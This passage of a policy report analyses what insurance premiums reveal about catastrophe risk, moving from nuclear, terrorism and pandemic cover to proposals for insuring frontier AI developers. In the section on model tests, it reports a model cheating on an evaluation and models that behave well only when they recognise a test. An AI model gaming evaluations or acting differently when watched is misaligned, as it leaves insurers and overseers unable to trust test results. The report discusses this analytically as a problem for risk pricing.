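The higher premium gives a frequency of once in 327 years. The researchers then adjusted A for two things that nearly cancelled out. ANI could invest a premium at about 11.5% interest for almost two years before paying a typical claim. But it was raising its limits faster than its investments grew, so the premiums it saved would have to pay for larger losses later. These adjustments widened the range to between once in 622 and once in 307 years.

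The table shows the results for all four kinds of nuclear insurance. For liability, the researchers used an average large loss of $73m to $93m instead of the full limit.

| Insurer and cover | Yearly premium per reactor | Limit | Implied yearly chance of a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI, liability | $0.27m–$0.75m | $160m | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 |
| ANI, property | $1m–$1.75m | $300m | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |
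| Nuclear Mutual Limited, property | $1.38m | $375m | 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277 |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, replacement power | $1.51m | $156m | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 |

The researchers summarize the two ANI rows with the figure of 1 in 400, with extremes of about 1 in 750 and 1 in 200. The other two insurers are mutuals, owned by the utilities they insure, and their premiums are much harder to interpret. Nuclear Mutual refunded unused premiums after a year without losses, and after an accident it could charge its members up to 14 times their ordinary premium. A mutual that plans to collect most of its money after an accident can charge very little beforehand. This matters for AI because Trout would like developers to form a mutual.

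### Before and after Three Mile Island

ANI set its 1981 premiums in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, so the insurers already knew that a serious accident could happen and roughly how much it would cost. The researchers' 75% figure for property cover also depends on that accident, because they calculated it by dividing a $300m loss at Three Mile Island by all of ANI's property losses up to 1980.

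By February 1981, American reactors of the standard type had operated for 517 reactor-years, or 416 without the small early plants, and had one accident that fitted the researchers' definition. Anyone could have got a rate close to 1 in 400 by dividing one accident by the smaller total. The 1981 premiums show that insurers charged about what the record justified, but not that they could have priced the accident before it happened.

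A footnote in the report gives a price from before the accident, which is a better test of foresight. In 1973 a researcher named Denenberg calculated a rate of 1 in 1,700 from what the liability pool charged for the last million dollars of cover. The next table shows how likely at least one accident in 517 reactor-years would be at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly chance per reactor | Chance of at least one accident in 517 reactor-years |
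|---|---|---|
| Premiums, set after the accident | 1 in 400 | 73% |
| Premium in 1973 | 1 in 1,700 | 26% |
| Government study in 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 3% |

On these figures, the insurers were closer than the government even before the accident, off by a factor of 12 rather than 50. However, the three rates describe different events. Denenberg's is the chance of a liability loss that uses up the whole limit, and by 1981 insurers had paid or set aside about $78m for Three Mile Island, only roughly half the limit. Chernick and colleagues also doubted his method, because operators had to buy the full amount of cover and the pool had no particular reason to price the last million dollars separately.

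The 1975 study estimated how often a reactor's core would melt and assumed that accidents causing major damage to the plant would be much more common. Trout treats 1 in 400 as the insurers' estimate of core damage, but Chernick and colleagues were estimating large insured losses. They wrote that their rate and the 1975 study's were not necessarily inconsistent. They suggested that the study might be biased or cover different events, that insurers might have disagreed with it, or that their own formula might lack a term.

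Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if every core melt had used up the $160m liability limit, the 1975 rate would have justified a premium of only about $12,700 a year. The average operator paid $380,000, 30 times as much. Insurers clearly did not base their prices on the government's number, and they were right not to.

### What the later record shows

Trout cites a 1992 memo from the NRC's executive director as evidence that the insurers were more accurate. The memo, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), describes how the agency's staff studied precursors, events that could have led to core damage, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The staff estimated the chance that each event would have ended in core damage, then added up these chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years.

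The result fell sharply after the 1970s. Taylor was confident about this trend but warned that the absolute level was very uncertain. The memo gives Trout little support because it doesn't compare insurers' estimates with the government's.

An earlier precursor study supports him better. According to NRC (1982), it put the rate of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. That is between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, almost the same as the range from ANI's premiums. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry regulates itself, thought the estimate was 30 times too high. According to NRC (1983), INPO gave credit for safety improvements made since Three Mile Island. It also counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982, which would lower the rate even if safety had not improved. Dividing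 the estimate by 30 gives between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 7,000, much closer to the 1975 study.

The 1980s passed without another accident like Three Mile Island. About 70 American reactors were operating at the start of the decade. If each had a 1 in 400 chance of a serious accident each year, there was a 17% chance that none would have one in ten years, so they may have been lucky. Taylor credits better operator training, clearer control rooms and more reliable back-up water supplies, among other changes. The premiums insurers set after the 1970s were probably about right for reactors as they had been during that decade.

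### Inspections and surcharges

Nuclear insurers have a much better record than cyber insurers of measuring how careful their policyholders are. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes regular inspections by specialised engineers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) turns the results into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. The factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports on the same plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. That index is usually private, so ANI probably didn't just copy it.

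This is good evidence that an insurer can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one without waiting for accidents, but it doesn't show that the surcharges are large enough to change how a plant operates. Chernick and colleagues cite a 1974 account of ANI's liability prices in which most of the variation among power reactors came from location and size. A large plant near a city paid more because an accident there would do more damage. Location and size are measures of activity, and they may explain much of the gap between the lowest liability premium in 1981, $273,000, and the highest, $750,000.

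Insurance was also cheap compared with the other costs of nuclear power. Chernick and colleagues calculated that an extra $1m a year would add less than 0.02 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour at a large plant, which cost $10m to $20m a year to operate and maintain.

The industry put its strongest pressure on careless operators through oversight rather than prices. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited have to join INPO, which does its own inspections. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

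ANI can be strict partly because it has a monopoly on the liability cover that operators must buy, so they can't switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions. Its engineers also inspect machines that change slowly, whereas an inspector who visited an AI developer every year might find a new model each time.

ANI has also succeeded in insuring only the first part of a disaster's losses. After inflation, its maximum cover has barely grown since 1957, though the government promised from the start to help with larger losses. Insurers have kept more of the risk over time and passed less to reinsurers. Trout takes this as a sign of confidence in their prices, but that confidence applies only to losses up to the limit.

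### Terrorism at no extra charge

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial insurance policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks caused $32.5bn of insured losses, more than any earlier event, and about $80bn of damage in total. With their capital depleted, many insurers excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

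The danger to O'Hare may have grown in September 2001, but not plausibly 275-fold, so at least one of the airport's two insurance prices was a very poor guide to the risk. The earlier price was almost certainly too low. The later one may have been too high, because insurers that have just lost much of their capital charge more to risk the rest. According to Trout and colleagues, the collapse of terrorism cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

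Trout concludes that insurers competently price risks they know about, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but fail badly with risks they haven't thought of. He counts reactor accidents among the known risks and the scale of the 2001 attacks among the unforeseen ones. He adds that governments and other businesses didn't foresee those attacks either.

But insurers did know about terrorism. Trout himself writes that earlier attacks in the United States and elsewhere had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that American insurers hardly reacted. They had recognised the risk and still charged nothing for it. They may not have imagined an attack costing $32.5bn, but if that makes terrorism an unrecognised risk, almost any pricing failure could count as one, because an insurer can always say afterwards that it knew about the danger but not its scale.

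Trout's evidence on COVID-19 raises a similar problem. Life insurers coped well because they had data from past epidemics and regulators required them to hold capital against another. Insurers that covered businesses' lost income lost heavily. Many of them thought they had excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them. These insurers had already considered the risk, so here too a failure to recognize it doesn't fully explain the losses.

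| Risk | What insurers had to go on | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | Engineering studies, then one large loss | Charged for it and inspected plants | Profitable, up to the limit |
| Pandemic, life insurance | Records of past epidemics | Modelled it and held capital | Coped well |
| Pandemic, lost business income | The same records | Often relied on exclusions | Heavy losses |
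| Terrorism before 2001 | Attacks costing hundreds of millions | Charged nothing extra | $32.5bn of losses |

The successful insurers had a way to estimate the risk, and either a law or a specialised business gave them a reason to do so. These cases suggest that knowing about a danger isn't enough to price it, though it may be necessary. Insurers know about AI catastrophe in general. Trout and colleagues list attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI systems. That puts AI catastrophe in Trout's first group, but insurers have no records of it comparable to life insurers' records of epidemics, and a disaster could take a form that isn't on the list.

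### Charging for vagueness

Insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure of a probability. In a survey experiment that Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther published in 1989, actuaries generally wanted a higher premium when the chance of a loss was vague than when it was precise, even if the best estimate was the same. Trout suggests that insurers do this to avoid the winner's curse, in which the company that wins a contract is the one that most underestimated its cost.

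For example, a $100m policy with a 1% yearly chance of paying out in full has an expected payout of $1m a year. Five insurers study the risk separately, and each is equally likely to estimate 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%. Their estimates are right on average, but the client buys from the cheapest, and the lowest of five estimates averages only 0.57%. If each insurer charged its own estimate, the winner would collect about $570,000 on average. To break even, each would have to charge nearly 1.8 times its estimate. If the estimates ranged only from 0.9% to 1.1%, charging 1.1 times would be enough.

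In this example the extra charge only makes up for the winner's low estimate, so the client still pays about $1m on average. But an insurer that had no rivals and added the same charge out of habit would charge a poorly understood developer more than an equally dangerous one that it understood well. That might encourage developers to let inspectors in, but it would also let a developer lower its premium by becoming easier to understand, without becoming any safer.

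Nuclear insurers had less reason to add such charges. They worked together in one pool, so they weren't competing with each other. The potential losses were also small for the industry. In 1980 ANI could lose at most $460m from a single accident, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half of that. Chernick and colleagues estimated that the rest was about 4% of a year's profits for the large American insurers they studied. They saw no strong reason for insurers to demand extra payment for the risk, which makes nuclear premiums easier to interpret than AI premiums would be.

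The nuclear industry also had many more plants than the AI industry has frontier developers. In one of the researchers' examples, 75 reactors each pay $2.19m a year for $1bn of cover, of which $1.86m goes towards losses. Without accidents, the pool saves $1bn in about seven years. Five AI developers paying the same premiums would need more than a century. They would have to pay much more or borrow capital from investors, and either would make the premium a worse guide to expected loss.

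### What a quote for AI cover implies

AI catastrophe insurance has no public price, but Trout reports that insurers might quote 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At those rates, $300m of cover would cost $18m to $30m a year. His figure for cyber insurance is 0.05–0.5%, so each dollar of AI cover would cost at least 12 times as much.

If insurers charge two to five times the expected payout, and every claim uses the full limit, then:

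yearly chance of a full-limit loss = rate on line ÷ λ

| Rate on line | Price is 2 times expected payout (λ = 2) | Price is 5 times expected payout (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3%, or once in 33 years | 1.2%, or once in 83 years |
| 10% | 5%, or once in 20 years | 2%, or once in 50 years |

The range from 1.2% to 5% is wide, and the true figure could easily be lower. Smaller claims would account for some of the expected payout. If they made up a quarter of it, as Chernick and colleagues assumed for reactor damage, the range would fall to 0.9% to 3.75%. The cost of capital could lower it further. An insurer that set aside the whole limit and owed its investors an extra 5% a year on it would need 5 percentage points of the quote to pay them. A 6% quote would then leave at most 1% for claims, expenses and profit, so λ would be at least 6.

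A full-limit loss on such a policy also need not be a catastrophe. A large copyright settlement would use up the $300m limit if the policy covered it. Suppose that one in a hundred full-limit losses was a disaster that did $100bn of damage. With a yearly chance of a full-limit loss between 1.2% and 5%, the expected damage from such disasters would be $12m to $50m a year. If one in ten full-limit losses was such a disaster, the expected damage would be ten times as high, but the insurer's expected payout would be the same.

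The quote suggests that insurers either consider AI companies far riskier than ordinary buyers of cyber insurance or understand them far less well. It can't show which, and it provides very little evidence about the chance of mass death.

### Prices from model tests

Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers base prices partly on performance tests rather than wait for loss records, treating the scores as "quasi-actuarial data". They write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so last year's claims would describe systems that few people still use. Cyber insurers do something similar when they hire people to try to break into a client's network. Under their proposal, AI insurers would also adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, and for correlated losses.

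In its simplest form, the calculation would start from:

expected yearly loss = number of uses × chance of failure per use × average cost of a failure

For example, a company's customer-service agent might handle a million requests a year. If it makes a costly mistake in 2 out of 10,000 test conversations, and the average mistake costs $500, the insurer expects 200 mistakes and $100,000 of losses a year. If λ is 2, the premium is $200,000. If the company then installs a filter that halves the failure rate in new tests, the insurer can cut the premium to $100,000 at the next renewal without waiting years for claims data.

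For this kind of loss, premiums based on tests could reflect how careful a client is more accurately than cyber premiums do. The insurer would measure whether a safeguard works instead of relying on a questionnaire about whether the client has one. A company that installed a filter badly would fail the tests and get no discount.

The method becomes much weaker when failures are rare. If a system passes every one of n independent trials, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the p that solves:

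(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A customer-service agent that passed all 1,000 of its tests could still make 3,000 mistakes a year, which would cost $1.5m at $500 each. An insurer could therefore defend any estimate of expected annual losses between zero and $1.5m. More trials would solve this problem, because test conversations cost little to run and mistakes in them are easy to recognise.

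Catastrophes are too rare for an insurer to estimate their probability by testing a model. Suppose people use a frontier model 10 billion times a year, and an insurer wants to show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. The chance per use would have to be below one in a trillion, and showing that would take about 3 trillion trials without a failure. Each trial would also have to resemble real use closely enough for a catastrophe to be possible, and the insurer would have to repeat the trials for every new model.

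### When the score is wrong

The formula also assumes that testers can measure what the system does. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating by the model. An insurer that set premiums in proportion to this number would charge at least 23 times as much using the highest result as using the lowest, for the same model behaving in the same way.

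Models that can recognise a test are a harder problem. If a model behaves well whenever it knows it is being tested, an insurer can't learn from those trials how it behaves the rest of the time. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because a pump doesn't work better when it is being watched. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails one that it recognises. Only 100 of 1,000 trials are then informative, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% when the model doesn't think it is being tested. That is nearly 30,000 failures in a million uses, ten times the number in the table. An insurer also wouldn't know what share of tests the model recognised, so it couldn't correct for this.

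Nuclear regulators had their own way of estimating disasters too rare to count. AI insurers could copy the NRC's precursor method and estimate how close each serious incident came to being a catastrophe. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 would be obvious candidates. For instance, if developers had four such incidents in ten developer-years, and each had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the estimated rate would be:

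4 × 1% ÷ 10 = 0.4%, or 1 in 250 per developer-year

The 1% figure is the method's weak point. NRC staff could trace how a pump failure might lead to core damage because engineers knew what each part of a reactor did, yet INPO's estimate was still 30 times lower than the one it was criticising. If two insurers disagreed that much about AI incidents, one would estimate 1 in 250 and the other 1 in 7,500. For $1bn of cover, their expected payouts would be $4m and about $130,000. The method would also depend on developers disclosing their own near misses, even though each disclosure would raise their premiums.

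## Could an insurance mandate for AI developers make premiums more informative?

A law requiring developers to buy catastrophe insurance would not guarantee accurate premiums. Trout argues that the result depends on who has to insure, against what, and with whom. According to CSIS, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on the system for nuclear power.

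### How developers differ from cyber clients

Cyber insurers sell millions of policies, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five developers each have a 1% chance every year of causing a $2bn claim, their combined expected loss is $100m a year, and a single claim equals 20 years of expected losses. There is about a 40% chance of a claim within the first ten years, when an insurer charging only the expected loss would have collected at most half of the $2bn. In the Gen Re example of 10,000 cyber clients, an average claim equals less than two days of expected losses.

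Developers also know far more about their products than any insurer does. A cyber insurer that has handled thousands of ransomware claims may know more about ransomware than its average client. But underwriters can't judge Anthropic's Mythos model for themselves, because Anthropic considers the model's hacking ability dangerous and restricts access to it. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, concluded that such restrictions, together with public tests that have become too easy, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

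Finally, a developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. Trout points out that either a catastrophe or a collapse in investors' confidence could make an AI company insolvent. Both could easily happen at once, because a disaster might destroy much of the company's value just as victims began to sue.

A $2bn policy would help those victims, but its price would reflect only the chance of losses up to $2bn. The table compares two developers that are equally likely to cause a disaster.

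| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 1% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | $3bn | $100bn |
| Expected harm per year | $30m | $1bn |
| Expected payout on a $2bn policy | $20m | $20m |

A safeguard that shrank D's disaster to the size of C's would prevent $970m of expected harm a year without changing D's premium.

Trout responds that companies probably stop adding precautions once the possible loss is large enough. He suggests that raising a cap on liability far above $200bn would make developers less active but no more careful. That is plausible for precautions that prevent both large and small disasters, such as guarding a model against theft, but less so for precautions that limit how far a disaster spreads, such as the ability to shut a model down quickly. A $2bn policy also covers only 1% of $200bn, so most of the incentive would still have to come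 from the developer's own assets.

### Two ways to write the mandate

Trout compares a mandate that he thinks would achieve little with one that he recommends.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
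| Policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Captives | Allowed | Pure captives barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | For example, an A rating from AM Best |

He expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad mandate. Uncertainty would raise premiums, while insurers seeking market share and claims data would lower them. Most would do a little modelling and then wait for claims, as cyber insurers did. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophe if the law let them.

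Even without exclusions, the premium would barely reflect the risk of catastrophe. Each year, a developer might have $3m in expected claims from ordinary accidents and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that uses up its $100m limit. The catastrophe adds only $100,000 to the expected payout. If its probability doubled, the expected payout would rise by about 3%, which nobody outside the insurer would notice. Insurers would learn more about ordinary AI accidents, which is useful, but the main purpose of a catastrophe mandate is to price catastrophic risk.

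Under a permissive mandate, the largest developers would use pure captives, which insure only their parent company, so no outsider would have money at stake in the price. Trout adds that a captive has little reason to protect its credit rating, because it doesn't need other customers. Smaller developers would have to buy cover on the open market at much higher prices. A compromise might allow captives only if they passed most of their risk to outside reinsurers.

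Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have billions of dollars at stake on a few clients, so it would need to assess the risk before any claims came in. Trout would require the insurer to have a strong credit rating so that it could resist pressure from developers to undercharge. The law could also require the insurer to search regularly for new kinds of threat.

Trout works for AIUC, but he finished this research before he joined, and the monopoly insurer he recommends might compete with his employer.

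### Who would sell a $2bn policy?

If a mandate required AI developers to insure against catastrophe, probably no insurer would sell them enough cover at first. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at very high prices, but he expects the market to fail much above $500m. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, but his estimate is consistent with the $300m limit that OpenAI reportedly obtained.

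Requiring insurance that nobody sells amounts to banning the activity. CSIS gives an example from shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, and in 2012 the United States and its European allies sharply cut Iran's oil exports by denying that insurance to ships carrying Iranian crude. To keep a mandate from halting AI development, Trout proposes two ways to create an insurer.

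The developers could form a mutual, which would insure them all and return any surplus to them. They could lend it their engineers, as nuclear companies have done with their own industry bodies. The government could help by promising not to challenge the mutual under antitrust law. A federal statute already shields much of the insurance business from that law.

If they refused, the government could create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which commercial insurers must sell the cover together. Trout expects this to bring higher premiums and a more hostile relationship with developers. He wants the government to hold this option in reserve as a threat, to make the mutual more attractive.

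The ban on exclusions would make capital harder to find. Cyber insurers argue that they can afford to sell ordinary cover only because they exclude war and infrastructure failure. A law could force insurers into a pool, but the pool would still need investors willing to back risks that insurers normally refuse. Trout and colleagues don't expect traditional insurers and reinsurers to supply most of a mutual's capacity, so developers would have to find much of it themselves.

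The premium would also depend on where the money came from. In the next table, each of the five developers has a 1% chance of a $2bn claim, and investors want an extra 5% a year on any capital they put at risk. The figures leave out expenses and profit.

| How the insurer would pay claims | Yearly premium per developer | Premium divided by limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pool with $10bn of capital, enough for all five policies | $120m | 6% |
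| Pool with $2bn of capital, enough for one claim | $40m | 2% |
| Mutual that collects expected claims now and the rest after a disaster | $20m | 1% |
| Mutual that collects everything after a disaster | Nothing | 0% |

A legislator could misread the premium in every row. One who saw it fall from $120m to $20m might think AI had become safer, when the insurer had only changed how it raised money. Premiums would be comparable from year to year only if the law fixed the amount of capital. Collecting only after a disaster is also risky, because the members might be unable to pay by then.

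### What happens to the price under a monopoly

Either of Trout's insurers would probably have a monopoly. Researchers were able to compare 26 filed price schedules for cyber insurance, but a monopoly would provide only one price, and the public would see it only if the law required disclosure. If a premium of 6% of the coverage limit was enough to pay for claims and capital, but the insurer charged 10%, no rival could undercut it.

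Trout suggests that the government regulate premiums or encourage a mutual insurer. But a regulator would need its own estimate of the risk to decide whether a premium was too high, and insurance was attractive partly because the government would not have to make such an estimate.

Trout's stronger argument for a monopoly is about safety. When insurers compete, rivals may copy the safety research that one insurer pays for and then take its clients. A monopoly keeps more of the benefit. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses, including research on housing insurance in Switzerland. These studies support the idea that a monopoly would inspect developers well, but they don't show that it would charge them the right price.

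Trout also argues that a monopoly insurer could do harm where victims have to prove negligence. Courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could therefore reduce claims by keeping industry standards low, and might oppose a developer that wanted to raise them. For this reason, Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

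A monopoly insurer could still produce some independent prices if it had to transfer part of its risk to outside reinsurers and publish what they charged.

### Rivals who insure one another

In a mutual, developers would pay for each other's mistakes. If five developers share losses equally and one has an expected loss of $20m a year, the other four bear $16m of it. They would have a good reason to inspect that developer and charge it a premium that reflects its risk, and they understand the technology better than an outside underwriter does. Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough to restrain its members, because none of them would control the board.

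That works if one member is more careless than the others, but not if they all make the same mistake. If every developer believed its yearly risk was 0.1% when it was really 1%, they would charge each other $2m instead of $20m, and none of them would have a reason to object.

This is a serious problem given Trout's own case for insurance. He argues that AI companies need insurers partly because their founders tend to be overconfident and the company most willing to race ahead has probably underestimated the danger. He wants experienced outsiders to correct this bias, but the members of a mutual would be the companies that have it. Reinsurers with their own money at stake could provide a check, and Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work closely with them, as the nuclear industry's mutual does.

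Competition between members creates another problem. Under a mandate, a developer without cover could not legally operate, so its rivals could use the mutual to shut it out. The antitrust exemption doesn't protect boycotts, and Trout says that the mutual could not exclude companies arbitrarily. That limit would protect new companies, but it might also make the mutual hesitate to reject a careless one, for fear that a court would treat the rejection as a boycott.

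### When harm and liability come apart

Liability insurers pay what their clients owe, which may be much less than the harm those clients cause. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few court decisions show who has to pay for damage by rogue AI agents, or how careful developers have to be. The companies that use a model also influence what it does, so they may share the blame.

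Such legal uncertainty would directly affect the premium. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2bn disaster, and its insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would make it pay. The expected annual payout is then $6m. If a new ruling raised the chance of liability to 90%, the expected payout would triple to $18m, even though the developer's models would be no more dangerous.

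Trout accepts that insurance works badly for harms that are spread thinly across many people, take a long time to appear or have no clear cause. He also considers the worry that insurers would lobby against wider liability. He replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American legal reforms found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

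To make liability match harm more closely, Trout proposes special rules for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for these events up to a high cap. Victims could claim only against the developer, so multiple insurers would not each have to hold capital against the same loss. Premiums would then depend less on predictions about lawsuits.

National law would not solve the problem for victims abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how courts, compensation and insurance markets differ between countries, and how hard it can be to decide which country's law applies. An insurer that expected few foreign victims to win their cases would charge little for harm to them, even if there were many victims.

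### Other ways to charge for the risk

Several proposals would replace or supplement a mandate. They differ in who would price the risk and what that party would know.

| Proposal | Who would set the price | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pool | The pool's underwriters | Inspections, model tests and incident reports |
| Mutual | Staff who answer to the developers | The same, plus members' own expertise |
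| Incident reporting first | Nobody at first, insurers later | Reports from many companies |
| Damages for near misses | Courts, after each incident | Evidence of what could have happened |
| Shared residual liability | No official price; each developer judges its rivals | What developers know about one another |
| Government as last insurer | A public agency | Classified tests and perhaps prediction markets |
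| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, with a surcharge from a safety index | Audits and public disclosures |

### Reporting before insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff would start by requiring AI companies to report their incidents, risks and safeguards. They expect that stricter liability would mainly bring in insurers who help developers avoid lawsuits, without making AI systems much safer. Governments and insurers could use the reports to find out which safeguards work.

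They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. The law limits penalties to $1m, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. In the latter case, the penalty would be less than 0.1% of the damage, so the law makes developers disclose their risks but charges them very little for creating them.

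CSIS recommends an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, based on the system the aviation industry uses to report safety problems. It considers the database the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on. Trout and colleagues want disclosure to be mandatory for severe incidents, and voluntary and anonymous for other incidents.

Anonymity would encourage developers to report near misses, because an insurer could not raise a company's premium over a report it could not trace. For the same reason, anonymous reports could help insurers decide how much to charge the industry as a whole, but not how much to charge each developer relative to the others. Insurers would need named reports or their own inspections to set those differences.

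Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. They also expect too few catastrophic incidents for insurers to build a statistical model. Reporting would mostly help with common accidents and near misses, and it wouldn't address the judgment-proof problem. But it could coexist with an insurance mandate. Trout also supports California's law, so the two sides disagree more about whether insurance could eventually work than about whether reporting should begin.

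### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and one of Trout's co-authors on the July 2026 report, has a different response to judgment-proof developers. Trout and colleagues write that he wants larger punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. A court can't collect $100bn from a company that doesn't have it, but it can make the company pay damages earlier, when something goes wrong on a smaller scale.

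For example, an AI system might cause $5m of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100bn disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100m, so the court would add $100m to the damages. A company with $20bn could pay this. If it had one such incident every ten years on average, the extra damages would cost it $10m a year, which equals the expected yearly harm from the disaster.

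This would also let insurers learn from near misses, which might happen every ten years, whereas the disaster itself would happen about once in 10,000 years. If the law let insurers cover the extra damages, they would have a reason to charge higher premiums to developers that had more near misses.

The damages depend on the court's estimate of how likely a disaster was. If a jury put the chance at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the damages would be $1bn. Insurers dislike this uncertainty, and Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure. Scholars disagree about whether allowing or restricting them would do more good.

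### Sharing the bill

Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed shared residual liability, under which the rest of the industry would pay whatever the responsible developer could not. Suppose a disaster does $100bn of harm and the developer that caused it can pay $20bn. Four rivals would owe the remaining $80bn, or $20bn each. If the developer had a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster each year, that risk would cost each rival an expected $20m a year.

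The rivals would then have a strong reason to watch each other, and they could notice dangers that an insurer would miss. But there would be no premium for anyone else to see unless they bought insurance against their share or formed a mutual to handle it. The four would also need $80bn between them after a disaster that might have ruined the whole industry.

### The government as insurer of last resort

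Trout looks to the government to cover losses that no private insurer could bear. The usual model is the American nuclear system, which Trout and colleagues describe as having three layers: about $500m from insurers, about $13bn from the nuclear industry collectively, and the government above that. If the same layers applied to a $100bn AI disaster, the government would cover around $86.5bn, so the fee it charged would matter far more than the price of the private policy.

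To set that fee, the government would have to choose a probability. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, its expected cost would be $86.5m, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be $8.65m. The government has some evidence that insurers lack, and Trout and colleagues suggest that it could share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer systems.

Trout also mentions prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, but he says they need considerable work. Rare disasters are hard to price this way. If a contract that pays $100 in the event of a catastrophe within a year trades at $1, the implied chance is 1%. A trader who thinks the true chance is almost zero can sell the contract, but may have to set aside $99 for a year to earn $1. A savings account might pay more, so the price could stay too high. For the very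 worst disasters, the price could instead be too low, since buyers might not expect to survive to collect.

A simple tax would be easier to administer. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed charge on each barrel. Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance for encouraging care, because a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

Tran also asks why taxpayers should underwrite private AI risk when the technology, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly provide a public good. CSIS supports preparing a federal backstop in stages but warns against copying the nuclear law. A nuclear accident happens at one of roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places in the United States, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. The government would therefore need new rules for deciding when a catastrophe had occurred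 and who should pay first.

### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds like those in the cyber market. Each developer would pay interest on bonds sold through a separate legal entity, which would keep the investors' money in safe assets so that it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

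The proposal calculates the developer's yearly payment as a share of the investors' money:

yearly payment = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

The risk multiple is the extra return that investors want for each unit of expected loss. It has been roughly 2 to 5 on ordinary catastrophe bonds. With an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, developers would pay 10–14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m would support a fund of about $350m to $500m. The market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years, according to AI Frontiers.

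The proposal's 2% is a guess, so the 10–14% is not evidence of the actual danger. A real sale would provide some evidence. If investors accepted 12%, and their risk multiple was between 2 and 5, their expected loss would be between 2% and 4%. That range is fairly narrow, but investors might demand a much higher multiple for such an unfamiliar risk. They might also want a higher return because an AI disaster would probably hurt their technology shares at the same time.

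The information in the bond's price would depend on which event triggered payment. If investors lost money only when a court awarded damages, the bond would have the same problem as liability insurance. If payment instead depended on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources by itself, the price would show the public how likely investors thought that event was, regardless of court rulings. But the event might cause little harm, and serious harm might occur without triggering payment. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes over responsibility but reveal little about any one developer.

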